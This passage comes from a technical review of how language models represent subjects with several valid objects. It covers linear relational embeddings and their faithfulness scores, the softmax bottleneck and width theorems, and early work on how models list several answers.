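Hernandez and colleagues did not train Wᵣ. They calculated it from the model's own Jacobian, a table of *h* by *h* numbers showing how much each number in *o* changes when each number in *s* changes slightly. For one subject s(i) with Jacobian J(i), this gives a straight-line approximation of F that is accurate close to s(i). Averaging over eight subjects gives one map for the relation:

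Wᵣ = average of J(i)

bᵣ = average of [F(s(i)) − J(i)s(i)]

The averaged matrix responds too weakly to differences between subjects, so it is scaled up by a factor β. In GPT-J, raising β from 1 to 2.25 lifted the average score from 0.43 to 0.59. The maps worked about as well on states from prompts that contained only the subject, which suggests that the subject's representation already contains the information before the prompt specifies a relation.

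### What faithfulness leaves out

That score is faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the LRE and the full model have the same top token. Hernandez and colleagues calculated it only for facts that the model got right, and compared only the first token of each answer. In GPT-J, it was 0.92 for a country's largest city and 0.88 for its capital, but 0.07 for a person's father and 0.06 for a company's CEO. Just under half of the relations scored above 0.6. Faithfulness was lowest for relations whose answers are names of people or companies, and they suggest that such names may be too numerous to encode linearly at a single layer.

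Hernandez and colleagues also used an approximate inverse of Wᵣ to change a subject's state so that the model would give another subject's answer, for example that Miles Davis plays the guitar. This succeeded in 81% of cases on average, so the directions that the maps pick out influence the model's answers.

The dataset lists one object per subject even where several are right, as with the colours of a fruit. This doesn't affect faithfulness, which only compares the LRE's top answer with the model's. But for the same reason, faithfulness is a poor measure of whether an LRE reproduces a set of answers. Suppose the model's top two answers are Lyon at 11% and Marseille at 10%, and an LRE reverses them. The LRE counts as unfaithful even though it reproduces the model almost perfectly. Another LRE could match the model's top answer, Paris, rank nine Belgian cities next, and still count as faithful.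 Hernandez and colleagues propose testing how well LREs estimate the model's distribution over candidate objects.

They looked below the top rank in one experiment. They gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that pushed it towards a false answer, for example by stating twice that the capital of England is Oslo. The model's top token was right for 2% of them. An LRE applied to the subject's state ("England") ranked the right object first for 54% and in the top three for 71%. So a state can hold an object that the model doesn't output, though they still looked for only a single object in each of these tests.

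### Two right answers and one output

A map from the subject's representation to an object's gives one output for each input. Suppose a subject has two objects, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a researcher fits a map by minimising the squared distance to both. The best possible output is their average, (0.5, 0.5), which matches neither object's vector. Its squared distance from each is 0.5, so the fit looks poor.

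A language model, however, ranks tokens by the dot product of its final state with each token's vector. The output (0.5, 0.5) gives both correct objects a score of 0.5 and an unrelated object at (−1, 0) a score of −0.5, so the two correct objects tie for first.

The same thing happens with *k* objects whose vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other:

| Right objects (*k*) | Squared distance from the average to each | Score of each right object | Score of an unrelated, perpendicular object |
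|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |

A map that returns only zeros has an error of 1. When a subject has 25 objects, the best map's error is only slightly lower, yet the map still ranks all 25 above everything unrelated. A large fitting error therefore does not show that the set of objects is missing from the subject's representation. In a real vocabulary the vectors overlap, and some wrong words may outrank the right ones, but the fitting error doesn't measure that either.

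LREs partly avoid the averaging problem because their target is the model's final hidden state rather than the vector of any one object. That single state can already favour several tokens, so an LRE could in principle reproduce a whole set of objects without error. Averaging becomes a problem when researchers fit a map to the objects one at a time.

Gupta, Boleda and Padó (2017), in *Distributed Prediction of Relations for Entities*, used an older kind of word vector and facts from the knowledge base Freebase to train a small neural network to predict an object's vector from a subject and a relation. In all seven subject areas, the network did worse on relations with more objects per subject (rank correlations from −0.15 to −0.35). They suggest that the network learns the centroid of the objects. For example, the centroid of the states in the United States might not resemble any individual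 state.

They scored rankings by mean reciprocal rank, which gives an object 1 point if it comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. They say this score can handle several right answers, but their formula ranks each right answer against all other objects, including the other right answers. A perfect ranking of 50 states would therefore average only 0.09, and they classed scores below 0.1 as bad. Unless their software removed the other right answers before ranking each one, part of the decline comes from the scoring.

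### Does pairing each object separately build in an error?

Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, also found that one-to-many and many-to-many relations were harder to fit. They studied 40 relations between words, starting from 100 entries for each. A word with several right partners entered the data separately with each of them. For every relation, they looked for two matrices, *L* and *R*, such that

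Ls + Ro = 0 for every related pair

|Ls + Ro|² ≥ 1 for every unrelated pair

where *s* and *o* are the vectors of the two words. All remaining combinations of the same subjects and objects served as unrelated pairs. The error is the average of |Ls + Ro|² over the related pairs, so zero is a perfect fit. They tried this with GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector, and with two fill-in-the-blank models.

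| Relations | GloVe | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional and derivational (such as verb forms) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encyclopedic (such as country and language), average | 0.470 | 0.469 | 0.455 |
| Lexicographic (such as synonyms), average | 0.920 | 0.814 | 0.836 |
| Binary antonyms | 0.331 | 0.325 | 0.326 |
| Part and whole | 1.302 | 1.107 | 1.169 |

The averaging problem doesn't apply to this equation, because neither matrix has to produce an object. In the two-object example, *R* can add up an object's two coordinates, which sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. If *L* sends the subject to −1, both sums are zero and the fit is perfect. Similarly, *R* can map every French city to the same value, one that stands for France, which is the easier many-to-one direction. A subject can have several objects, each paired with it separately, without causing any error as long as no other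 subject shares them.

Error is unavoidable when subjects share some of their objects but not all. For example, suppose a relation pairs Canada with its official languages, English and French, the United Kingdom with English, and France with French. If all four related pairs gave exactly zero, *L* would have to treat the United Kingdom like Canada, because both cancel English. Canada also cancels French, so the United Kingdom would too. But the United Kingdom and French are an unrelated pair, which must give at least 1. The smallest possible average error under these constraints is 0.1, whatever vectors the words have.

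The pattern of shared objects may explain most of the encyclopedic result. A GloVe vector has 300 numbers, and a matrix can map up to 300 linearly independent vectors to any chosen points. The derivational relations had at most 202 related pairs, so a matrix should fit them perfectly even if every word had a random vector. The encyclopedic relations had at most 284 pairs, so unless the word vectors happened to be linearly dependent, only partial sharing could prevent a perfect fit. This would explain why three very different models had nearly equal errors. It is also consistent with an observation by Nedumpozhimana and colleagues that India's link to Malayalam was easier to fit than its link to English, which many other countries share. They report no control with random vectors, which would show whether this explanation is correct.

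The part–whole errors of 1.1 to 1.3 must also come from the search, which covered only matrices of a restricted form to keep the calculation simple. With about 100 subjects, there should be an *L* that sends every subject to the same point, at distance 1 from zero. Using this *L* and setting *R* to zero would satisfy every constraint with an error of exactly 1, lower than the search found. These figures don't show whether a word's vector holds its set of objects, because the method never ranks the objects for a given subject.

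### Why capitals decode and fathers do not

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, fitted LREs to a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, and found that faithfulness again varied widely between relations. It was 87.5% for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father. They asked whether they could predict such differences from the subject's state before fitting a map for the relation.

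Their tool, the entity lens, uses one neutral prompt for every relation, such as "France is known for". It takes Jacobians at eight or so other subjects of the same type and applies them to the difference between the subject's state and theirs:

entity lens(s) = average of J(i)(s − s(i))

Decoding the result gives a ranking of tokens that the model associates with the subject. Rohweder and colleagues looked up where the model's answer to a question about a particular relation fell in this ranking. Across 28 relations, those whose answers typically ranked higher also had higher LRE faithfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.7355. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. In Qwen3 8B, plain early decoding predicted faithfulness better (0.79).

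The result suggests that an object is easier to decode linearly when the model strongly associates it with the subject. When the model wrote freely about a city, it mentioned the city's country in 96% of cases, but when it wrote about a person, it mentioned the person's father in only 11%. If the same holds among the valid objects for a single subject, Paris and Lyon should be easier to read from the state for France than a small French town that the model has also learned about.

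Rohweder and colleagues also considered cardinality, but they measured it as the number of subjects per object. This number ranges from 1 to 189 and is highest for the relation between landmarks and continents, because many landmarks share one continent. It correlated only weakly with faithfulness (0.355). They did not vary the number of objects per subject, which is what makes a relation one-to-many. The low score for fathers cannot result from having several valid answers, because each person has only one father. A relation such as "has child" could therefore score badly just because its answers are people's names, however many children each parent has.

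Another experiment by Rohweder and colleagues comes closer to reading two objects from one subject. They split each LRE into an anchor, the constant vector that the map adds for every subject, and a term that depends on the subject (βWᵣs). They tested 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The full LREs gave the correct capital for 12 countries and the correct largest city for 12. For each country, they then combined each anchor separately with the same subject term, computed under the neutral prompt. This gave seven correct capitals with the capital anchor and four correct largest cities with the other, while the anchors alone gave none. So the subject term can support either of two cities, both right answers to "has city", and the anchor helps select one. However, the numbers are small, and the researchers don't report for how many countries both answers were correct.

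The subtraction in the entity lens could also hide objects that the subject shares with the reference entities. For a group of French-speaking people, the median rank of "French" worsened from 47 to 665 when all eight reference people were also French speakers. Using France and Belgium as references when reading Switzerland's languages might suppress French in the same way. A version of the lens without the subtraction did not have this problem.

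A map can also rank the right words highly without being specific to the relation. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) trained linear maps for many relations and applied each map to the subjects of all the others. Some maps gave the right object for over 70% of another relation's subjects. They also call this faithfulness, but they compare the map's output with the true object rather than the model's answer. They concluded that the maps extract broad properties such as "the country of this thing". A map for French cities might similarly return anything the model associates with France, including the Loire as well as Lyon.

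### Comparing whole distributions

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, use a stricter standard than agreement on the top answer. They choose a list of possible answers and record the probability the model gives each one when given the question. Then they train a linear probe to predict all of these probabilities from the model's hidden state for the text without the question. They measure the difference between the predicted and recorded probabilities by KL divergence.

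Their subjects were whole sentences, and the questions were about each sentence's language, tense, subjectivity and truth. For tense, the probe matched the top answers of both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B with an F1 score of 0.95. But the KL divergence was 0.02 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma, a tenfold difference that a test of only the top answers would have missed.

LREs did much worse than the new probe on most of these questions. Valer and colleagues attribute this partly to the Jacobian approximation and the choice of β, but the LREs also needed a different prompt. A low LRE score may therefore reflect the method as much as the state it is used to read.

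The same approach could work for sets if the list of possible answers contained cities. Each question Valer and colleagues used has one right answer per sentence, so their results show how a model spreads its uncertainty, not how it represents several correct objects. As with next-word prediction, a probe could score well while missing a dozen small towns. It could even score well without using information about the subject if the model gave nearly the same distribution every time. Valer and colleagues found this for Gemma on subjectivity and added a separate score to detect it.

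### Subjects as sums of their attributes

There is a theoretical reason to expect a linear map to return sets. In the small transformer that Ravfogel and colleagues studied, a subject's vector comes to hold a sum of its attributes. A linear map applied to a sum gives the sum of its results on the parts. If the state for France contained the sum of the vectors for Lyon and Marseille, a map that kept only the cities would return that sum. In the two-object example, the sum is (1, 1), which ranks the objects equally, as (0.5, 0.5) does.

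Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether attributes are linearly readable in five pretrained models. Every subject in their experiments has exactly one attribute per relation, so they did not test subjects with several valid answers. For each relation, they trained an affine map from the subject's state to the output-matrix row for the object's first token. At the best layer, the mean reciprocal rank of the right token averaged 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films. For people, it was already 0.44 before the first layer. The best layers were generally between half and four-fifths of the way through the network. On a separate set of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, the right token ranked first 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the relation's most common object.

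This reads objects more directly than an LRE does, since the map goes straight to an object's vector. With several objects, it would also have the averaging problem. Ravfogel and colleagues trained their maps to maximise cosine similarity with the target, and the average of 25 perpendicular object vectors has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with each. As with squared error, the similarity would be poor even if all 25 objects ranked at the top.

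A sum can also mislead, as their small transformer shows. When they made the vectors too narrow to keep the attributes apart, 78–84% of the errors were attributes of the right subject but the wrong relation. At a width of 48, the model split its probability almost evenly between the right attribute and the subject's other attributes. If something similar happened with France, the president and the currency would appear among the cities. So several high-scoring words linked to France are not enough to show that a map produces a set of cities.

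### A test for sets

None of these studies measures how many of a subject's valid objects a map recovers at once, but existing methods could. A researcher could fit an LRE for "has city", apply it to countries not used in the fitting, and look at the top *k* tokens for each country, where *k* is its number of valid objects in the dataset. If a country has four listed cities and three of them are in the top four tokens, the score is 0.75. This is both the share of valid objects that the map found and the share of its answers that are right, because there are *k* of each.

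Two comparisons would make the score easier to interpret. The first is the same count for the full model's top *k* tokens, which shows how much of the set the map could be expected to recover, since the model itself might rank only two of the four cities highly. The second is the count for a fixed list of the most common cities, used for every country, which shows how well a map could score without using the subject. The candidates should also include French rivers and Italian cities, to distinguish a map that picks out cities in France from one that picks out anything French or any city.

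To measure the effect of *k*, the test should compare subjects within one relation, such as parents with one child and parents with four. Comparing capitals with children would mix the effect of set size with the difficulty of people's names. Scoring by first tokens is also riskier for sets than for single objects. In the data of Hernandez and colleagues, the names of the 968 fathers begin with only 400 different tokens, and French cities that begin with "Saint" or "La" would be hard to tell apart. A test could leave out such names or score complete names.

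A high score would show that several objects are linearly readable from one state, but the model might still use a nonlinear route when it writes a list. Editing the state could help test this. If a researcher used the map to replace Lyon with Turin in the state for France, Lyon's logit should fall and Turin's should rise, while Marseille's stays the same. Ravfogel and colleagues ran a similar check in their small transformer and found that they could change a subject's attribute for one relation without disturbing its attributes for other relations. This may be harder within a single relation, because the vectors for Lyon and Marseille are probably much more similar than those for a person's birthplace and occupation.

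## How many valid answers one hidden state can express

At each answer step, whatever the model has recalled about France must pass through one hidden state *x* of *h* numbers, which the output matrix *W* turns into *d* logits. In many current models, *h* is a few thousand and *d* is above 100,000, so most lists of *d* logits do not correspond to any *x*. Even if a model has stored every French city, it may have no hidden state that gives them all the highest logits at once.

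### The softmax bottleneck

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, described the limit with a table *A* of true log probabilities, which has one row for each context and one column for each token. A model's logits form a table of the same shape. Since that table is a product of hidden states and output vectors with *h* numbers each, its rank is at most *h*. In other words, every row is a weighted sum of at most *h* independent rows. Adding a constant to all the logits in a row doesn't change the softmax, which gives the model one extra dimension. The condition is therefore

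if h < rank(A) − 1, the model gets the probabilities wrong in at least one context

The effect is easiest to see when the hidden state is a single number, x. Three tokens with output vectors 1, 2 and 3 then get logits of x, 2x and 3x, so the second token can never alone have the highest logit, whatever the rest of the model computes.

Yang and colleagues suspected that the rank for natural language is close to the size of the vocabulary, but could not prove it because nobody knows the true probabilities. To allow a higher rank, they proposed a mixture of softmaxes, which computes several distributions from different vectors and averages them.

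The condition requires exact probabilities for every token in every context, so a model violates it by giving "the" a probability of 0.0011 instead of 0.0010 after a single prompt. The condition doesn't establish whether Lyon, Marseille and Lille can all rank in the top three.

### A wrong word between two right ones

Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, looked instead at the order of the top few words. To favour two answers equally, a model needs a hidden state that points between their output vectors, but a wrong word's output vector may also lie there, which can make the model favour that word too.

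Suppose Lyon is at (1, 0), Nice is at (0, 1) and Turin, a wrong answer, is at (0.6, 0.6).

| Token | Output vector | Score for the state (0.5, 0.5) | Score for the state (−0.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | (1, 0) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Nice | (0, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Turin | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| An unrelated word | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | 0.5 |

When the hidden state is halfway between the two right answers, Turin scores highest. For any hidden state, Turin's score is 0.6 times the sum of the other two cities' scores, so both can outscore it only if that sum is negative. The last column shows such a case, but there an unrelated word scores highest.

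A third dimension could solve the problem. If Lyon and Nice had a third coordinate of 1 and Turin had 0, the state (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) would give the right answers 1.0 each and Turin 0.6. But extra width only helps if training uses it to separate these words, and Chang and McCallum argue that it often doesn't. Output vectors tend to preserve analogies, so that

king + woman ≈ queen + man

If the two sides were exactly equal, the scores of "king" and "woman" would have the same sum as those of "queen" and "man" for every hidden state, so "king" and "woman" could never be the top two. In real models the sides differ slightly, so this ranking is possible in principle, but the model may need a hidden state with a very large norm to produce it.

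Chang and McCallum tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 Small on sentences that mention two words and end with one of them. In one sentence, the writer has visited Paris and Germany and prefers one of the two. Paris and Germany are opposite corners of a parallelogram whose other corners are France and Berlin. GPT-2 gave Paris 89.3%, France 4.5% and Germany 3.3%, so a wrong answer outranked a right one. A version with three softmaxes gave Paris 54.4% and Germany 38.9%, with France third.

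The pattern held on average for the capitals of well-known countries. On pairs from opposite corners, a plain mixture of softmaxes cut perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 3.30 to 2.18. On pairs from neighbouring corners, such as Paris and France, perplexity fell only from 2.42 to 2.26. For family words, the source of the king and woman example, the mixture helped little with either kind of pair. The researchers also froze the output vectors, so the models could not learn to move the interfering words away.

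These prompts mix a city with a country, whereas the objects of one relation are normally all of one type. ProtoQA is closer to a one-to-many relation because its questions each have several acceptable answers. One question is what people usually do before they leave for work. Chang and McCallum's best output layer raised GPT-2 Medium's score from 35.2% to 36.7% when they counted three answers per question. With ten answers, the score went from 45.0% to 45.4%, within the margin of error. Interfering words were probably not the main obstacle on these questions.

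### Twice as wide as the set

A better choice of output vectors can avoid interference altogether if *h* is large enough. Zucchet and colleagues proved that a model can represent every uniform distribution over *k* tokens if and only if

h ≥ 2k

for a vocabulary of at least 2k + 2 tokens that is also larger than *h*. The theorem assumes that we can choose *W* and the hidden states freely, but the same *W* has to work for every possible set of *k* tokens. The representation is exact only in the limit. A softmax never outputs zero, so the wrong tokens' probabilities approach zero as the hidden state gets longer.

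The proof that a width of 2k is enough uses polynomials. Give each token a different number *t* and the output vector (t, t², t³, …) up to the power *h*. The score of a token is then a polynomial in *t*, and the hidden state contains its coefficients. For a set of valid tokens, choose

score = constant − product of (t − v)² over all valid tokens *v*

The product is zero at each valid token and positive at every other token, so the valid tokens tie for first place. The hidden state needs 2k numbers because the product has degree 2k.

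In an example with six cities, the right answers are Lyon (t = 2) and Nice (t = 5). With k = 2, the width is 4, and the hidden state is (140, −69, 14, −1).

| City | *t* | Score | Score if the last number is −0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | 1 | 84 | 84.0 |
| **Lyon** | 2 | 100 | 100.2 |
| Turin | 3 | 96 | 96.8 |
| Geneva | 4 | 96 | 98.6 |
| **Nice** | 5 | 100 | 106.3 |
| Ghent | 6 | 84 | 97.0 |

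Lyon and Nice each get 49.1% of the probability, and wrong cities get the other 1.8%. Doubling every number in the hidden state would reduce that 1.8% to 0.03%.

Zucchet and colleagues use Radon's theorem to show that a smaller width is not enough. Any *h* + 2 points in *h* dimensions can be split into two groups such that some weighted average of one group equals some weighted average of the other. If the points are token vectors and *h* is less than 2*k*, the smaller group has at most *k* tokens. Suppose only the tokens in that group are valid. For every hidden state, the weighted average score is the same in both groups, so the valid tokens cannot all score above the wrong ones. For example, king and woman can form one group and queen and man the other, with equal weights.

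The theorem is compatible with Chang and McCallum's argument because it shows only that a suitable *W* exists, and training may produce a different one. The theorem is also a worst-case result that covers every set of *k* tokens, even arbitrary ones such as "Lyon", "seven" and "because". A set of related tokens can need far fewer dimensions. If all French cities had a 1 in some coordinate and all other tokens had a 0, a hidden state could favour all the French cities, however many there were, using that coordinate alone.

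### Imperfect hidden states

When one number in the hidden state is off by 1%, as in the last column of the table, Nice's score moves six points ahead of Lyon's, and Lyon's probability drops from 49.1% to 0.2%. The polynomial construction is this fragile because the gaps it leaves between right and wrong tokens are tiny relative to the lengths of the vectors, and they shrink quickly as *k* grows.

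A real network computes its hidden states only approximately, so Zucchet and colleagues also proved a version that tolerates small errors. It uses random output vectors and requires a width of order

k log(d/k)

The logarithm reflects the number of sets the model has to tell apart, since there are roughly (d/k) to the power *k* ways to choose *k* tokens from *d*. More width reduces chance overlaps between random vectors, which leaves a usable gap for every set. But larger sets require more precision, because the error a hidden state can tolerate shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k if *h* grows only as required.

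For a model with h = 4,096, the first theorem allows sets of up to 2,048 tokens. This table compares the two requirements for a vocabulary of 50,000.

| Valid tokens (*k*) | Width needed with perfect hidden states | k log(d/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 29 |
| 25 | 50 | 190 |
| 500 | 1,000 | about 2,300 |
| 2,048 | 4,096 | about 6,500 |

The last column has to be multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. If that constant were 10, a width of 4,096 would be enough for about 60 tokens, which still covers most short lists. Width alone therefore can't explain why a model fails to name three or four objects. BART-base, which listed all four children of a parent only 2.2% of the time, has a width of 768, enough for 384 tokens under the first theorem.

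The limit may be tighter in earlier layers, which may have to read individual objects from a hidden state, not just rank tokens. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, an ICML 2026 paper, shows that if *k* features are active at once and a linear map must be able to read each of them, the width *h* has to grow roughly as *k*². Intuitively, random directions overlap by about 1/√*h*, and in the worst case *k* overlaps add up to *k*/√*h*. For a width of 4,096, √*h* is 64, so the limit is in the tens or hundreds of features, depending on the constants. This limit applies to features inside the model, and one city need not correspond to one feature.

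### Leakage in trained models

Zucchet and colleagues then tested whether transformers have more trouble with larger sets. From TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories, they built an artificial language in which each word depends only on the previous two. The language had 2,000 words and about 1.1 million word pairs, and they knew the true distribution of the next word after every pair. They trained a four-layer transformer with 4 million parameters and a width of 256 on 98 million words.

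Among pairs that were equally common in training, the model's error grew with the effective number of possible next words. The model also gave more probability to words that could not follow the pair, so its predictions were more spread out than the true distributions.

A model can leak probability to wrong tokens and still rank every right answer above them. If 25 French cities share 80% of the probability equally, each has 3.2%. If the other 20% is spread evenly over 50,000 wrong tokens, each of those has 0.0004%. The top 25 tokens would all be right, yet one in five random samples would be wrong. Cutting off low-probability tokens would fix this, but it would not fix a case where Turin outranks Nice, because any cutoff that removes Turin also removes Nice. For errors caused by the softmax bottleneck, *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) proposes using *W* to work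 out which tokens could be affected, whatever their rank.

To find the causes of the errors, Zucchet and colleagues changed one part of the set-up at a time:

- More parameters or longer training helped about equally for large and small sets.
- A wider input to the output matrix helped mainly where many words could come next, and made almost no difference where only one could.
- Training on the full true distribution, instead of one sampled word at a time, also helped mainly with large sets.

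The second result fits the theorem. The output layer's width varied from 32 to 1,024 while the rest of the transformer stayed at 256, so widening it beyond 256 could not add room. At a width of 32, the theorem guarantees room for only 16 arbitrary tokens, fewer than many pairs of words need. But a narrower output layer also has fewer weights to store information and can make the layers before it harder to train. The experiment therefore shows that width matters for large sets, but not that the geometric limit is the reason.

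Nobody knows the true distribution for real text, so Zucchet and colleagues substituted the predictions of OLMo-2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and compared the smaller OLMo-2 1B with it. They ran both models on 100,000 passages of 512 tokens. To estimate how often similar contexts had appeared in training, they counted how many other hidden states in the larger model were close to each context's hidden state.

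At a given estimated frequency, the two models disagreed more when more tokens were plausible under the larger one. The effective number of tokens explained up to 37% of the variance in disagreement (on a log scale), and a count of tokens above a very low threshold explained up to 68%.

Both stand-ins have weaknesses. If the two models make the same mistake, such as giving probability to the same wrong city, the comparison doesn't detect it. Where they differ, the 13B model may be wrong. On the artificial language, the frequency estimate had a correlation of 0.86 with the true frequency when every position in the text counted equally, but only 0.30 when each distinct context counted once. The estimate is therefore unreliable for rare contexts, and a prompt about a small country's towns could well be one.

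The comparison is good evidence that small models reproduce a larger model's spread-out distributions less accurately. It can't separate the effect of width from the effects of storage and training, because the two models differ in all three. Ordinary text also has many possible continuations for reasons unrelated to facts, so the results don't measure how well either model represents the cities of France.

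### Expressible but hard to learn

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, point out that despite the softmax bottleneck, a model with a width of only 2 can rank the right token first in every context and give it the right probability to any desired precision, however large the vocabulary. This is possible if the output vectors lie at different points on a circle. A hidden state that points in the direction of one token's vector gives that token the highest score, and lengthening the state raises the token's probability from 1 divided by the vocabulary size towards 1.

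This agrees with the h ≥ 2k theorem for k = 1. Two answers are harder to express because only neighbouring tokens on the circle can tie for the highest score. If Lyon and Nice are on opposite sides, every hidden state that scores them equally gives some other token a higher score.

Basri and Jacobs (2026), cited by Godey and Artzi, prove in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* that even a model with a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities to its top *m* tokens for fairly large *m*, though the probabilities of the rest may be inaccurate. Their experiments with random and trained matrices support this result. They also derive an upper limit on *m* for any trained matrix.

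This fits the case of French cities better than a uniform distribution does, because Paris can be more probable than Lyon and the exact probabilities of thousands of wrong tokens don't matter. Given this and the h ≥ 2k theorem, limits on what one hidden state can express are an unlikely explanation for failures on small sets.

Training may fail to find a suitable hidden state even when one exists. Godey and Artzi trained transformers with a width of 576 on an artificial language in which each sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol. A width of 2 would be enough to express the right predictions, but training became harder as the vocabulary grew. With 131,072 symbols, the models didn't learn the task properly at any learning rate tested, even though each symbol appeared about 300 times in the training data.

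They attribute this to the output matrix, which also compresses the training signal. The correction for each prediction has *d* numbers, but only the part that passes through *W* reaches the earlier layers. In five families of pretrained models, 95–99% of the signal's norm was lost at this point. They also trained 2-billion-parameter models that differed only in the width of this last step. The widest (4,096) matched the final loss of the narrowest (32) with about one-sixteenth as much training.

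Each symbol in the artificial language is followed by only one valid answer, so a poor result from a narrow model is not by itself evidence that its hidden states can't hold a set of valid answers. Godey and Artzi did not test whether the lost signal does more damage when there are several valid answers.

### Tokens are not entities

These results all count tokens, but the objects of a relation are entities such as cities or people, and there can be more or fewer tokens than entities. For example, Saint-Étienne, Saint-Denis and Saint-Malo may all begin with the token "Saint", so the three cities share one entry in the first distribution. The model chooses among them later, from a new hidden state. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a favourite actor called Ryan, where the model chooses between "Reynolds" and "Gosling"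 only after the first name.

One hidden state can therefore express far more entities than the number of first tokens it favours. If 100 first tokens each had ten valid continuations, they would cover 1,000 names, and no hidden state would have to favour more than 100 tokens. But one city can have several valid first tokens, for example with and without a capital letter, and a sentence can correctly continue with "the" before any name appears. A shared token can also hide an error, because "Saint" could be the start of "Saint Petersburg" even when that city is a wrong answer.

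Writing a list requires even less from each hidden state, because the model only has to rank one new French city first at each answer step. Width matters more when several answers must come from the same prompt, as when a user samples a one-word answer many times or a researcher checks whether the top *k* tokens are all valid. The beam search that Nagasawa and colleagues used is a mixed case, because only the first tokens of the names are ranked in a single distribution.

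## How several answers are promoted at once

One hidden state can hold several valid answers, but a model could still retrieve them one at a time, activating Paris at the first answer step and Lyon only at the second. Yan and Jia tested this by looking inside two models, and their study provides the most direct evidence so far on whether several answers are active at once.

### Two candidate mechanisms

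In the first mechanism they considered, retrieval changes from step to step. Some attention heads detect which cities are already on the list and change where later heads attend, so that a different head fetches a different city each time. The later heads could all read from the token "France", because each extracts its own part of a hidden state, and one part might hold Paris while another holds Lyon. Earlier research had found heads that redirect other heads in this way when a model completes a sentence about John and Mary and must avoid repeating "John".

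In the second mechanism, the model retrieves all the answers at every step, including any it has already written. Other components lower the logits of the used answers, and the two effects add up in the residual stream. The table shows how this could work, with made-up logits.

| | Paris | Lyon | Marseille | Model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: recall only | 8 | 7 | 6 | Paris |
| Step 2: recall, minus 5 for Paris | 3 | 7 | 6 | Lyon |
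| Step 3: recall, minus 5 for Paris and Lyon | 3 | 2 | 6 | Marseille |

The two mechanisms differ most clearly at step 1, when there is nothing to suppress yet. The first would promote only Paris, and the second would promote all three cities.

### Lists the models got right

Yan and Jia studied Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Both models have 32 layers and are tuned to follow instructions. Yan and Jia asked each model to name three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They worded the prompt for each relation in three ways, such as "List three cities from France" and "Name three cities located in France".

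The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so each prompt gave one fixed list. Yan and Jia kept a list only if all three answers matched entries in their dataset. These are the averages over the three wordings:

| Relation | Subjects | Llama, fully correct | Mistral, fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and cities | 168 | 122 (72.8%) | 118 (70.2%) |
| Artist and songs | 2,077 | 276 (13.3%) | 221 (10.6%) |
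| Actor and films | 8,790 | 1,235 (14.1%) | 799 (9.1%) |

The low scores for songs and films aren't all due to missing knowledge. Many of the artists and actors are obscure, some of the data was out of date, and the matching was strict. For example, "Mission: Impossible" counted as wrong if the dataset had only "Mission: Impossible – Fallout". Prompt wording also mattered, at least for Mistral on films, where one prompt gave 965 correct lists and another gave 528.

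The input at each answer step was all the text before that answer's first token. At step 1 this might be "List three cities from France: 1." and at step 2 the same text with "Paris 2." added. Yan and Jia measured what each layer added at the last position and averaged the results, giving equal weight to each model, relation and wording. A single list of cities therefore counts about ten times as much in Llama's results as a single list of films.

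### Measuring what each layer adds

They used early decoding on the output of every attention and MLP layer. For an update *u*, which is either kind of output at the last position, the formula is

logits = W · norm(u)

where *W* is the output matrix and *norm* is the rescaling that the model applies to its final hidden state before multiplying by *W*. Yan and Jia took the size of this rescaling from the final hidden state, not from *u* itself. Otherwise a tiny update would be blown up to the same size as a large one. With one shared scale, the logits of all the updates, plus those of the original token vector, add up to the model's final logits.

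An attention layer mixes information from many tokens, so this formula can't show how much of its output came from "France". Yan and Jia introduced a method called Token Lens for this. It keeps only the part of the output that comes from a chosen group of tokens. For head *i* in layer *l*, this part is

u(l, i) = Σ p(j) v(j), summing over the chosen tokens *j*

where p(j) is the head's attention weight from the last position to token *j*, and v(j) is the value vector that the head computes for that token. The layer joins the results of its heads end to end and multiplies them by a matrix O(l):

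u(l) = O(l) [u(l, 1), u(l, 2), …]

Early decoding of u(l) then gives the logits that the layer contributes by attending to those tokens.

For MLP layers, Yan and Jia used attention knockout from the last position to the subject, in all layers at once, and compared each MLP layer's output before the change, m(l), with its output after it, m′(l):

difference = logits of m(l) − logits of m′(l)

Suppose an MLP layer gives "Lyon" a logit of 2.0 normally and 0.5 when the last position can't attend to "France". The difference of 1.5 is the part of the promotion that depends on attending to the subject.

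### From "France" to three cities

Yan and Jia first used causal tracing to check that the subject matters. Restoring MLP outputs mattered most at the subject's token in early layers and at the last position in late layers, while restoring attention outputs mattered most at the last position in the middle layers. Restoring outputs at these places raised the probability of the next answer by about 0.55 on average.

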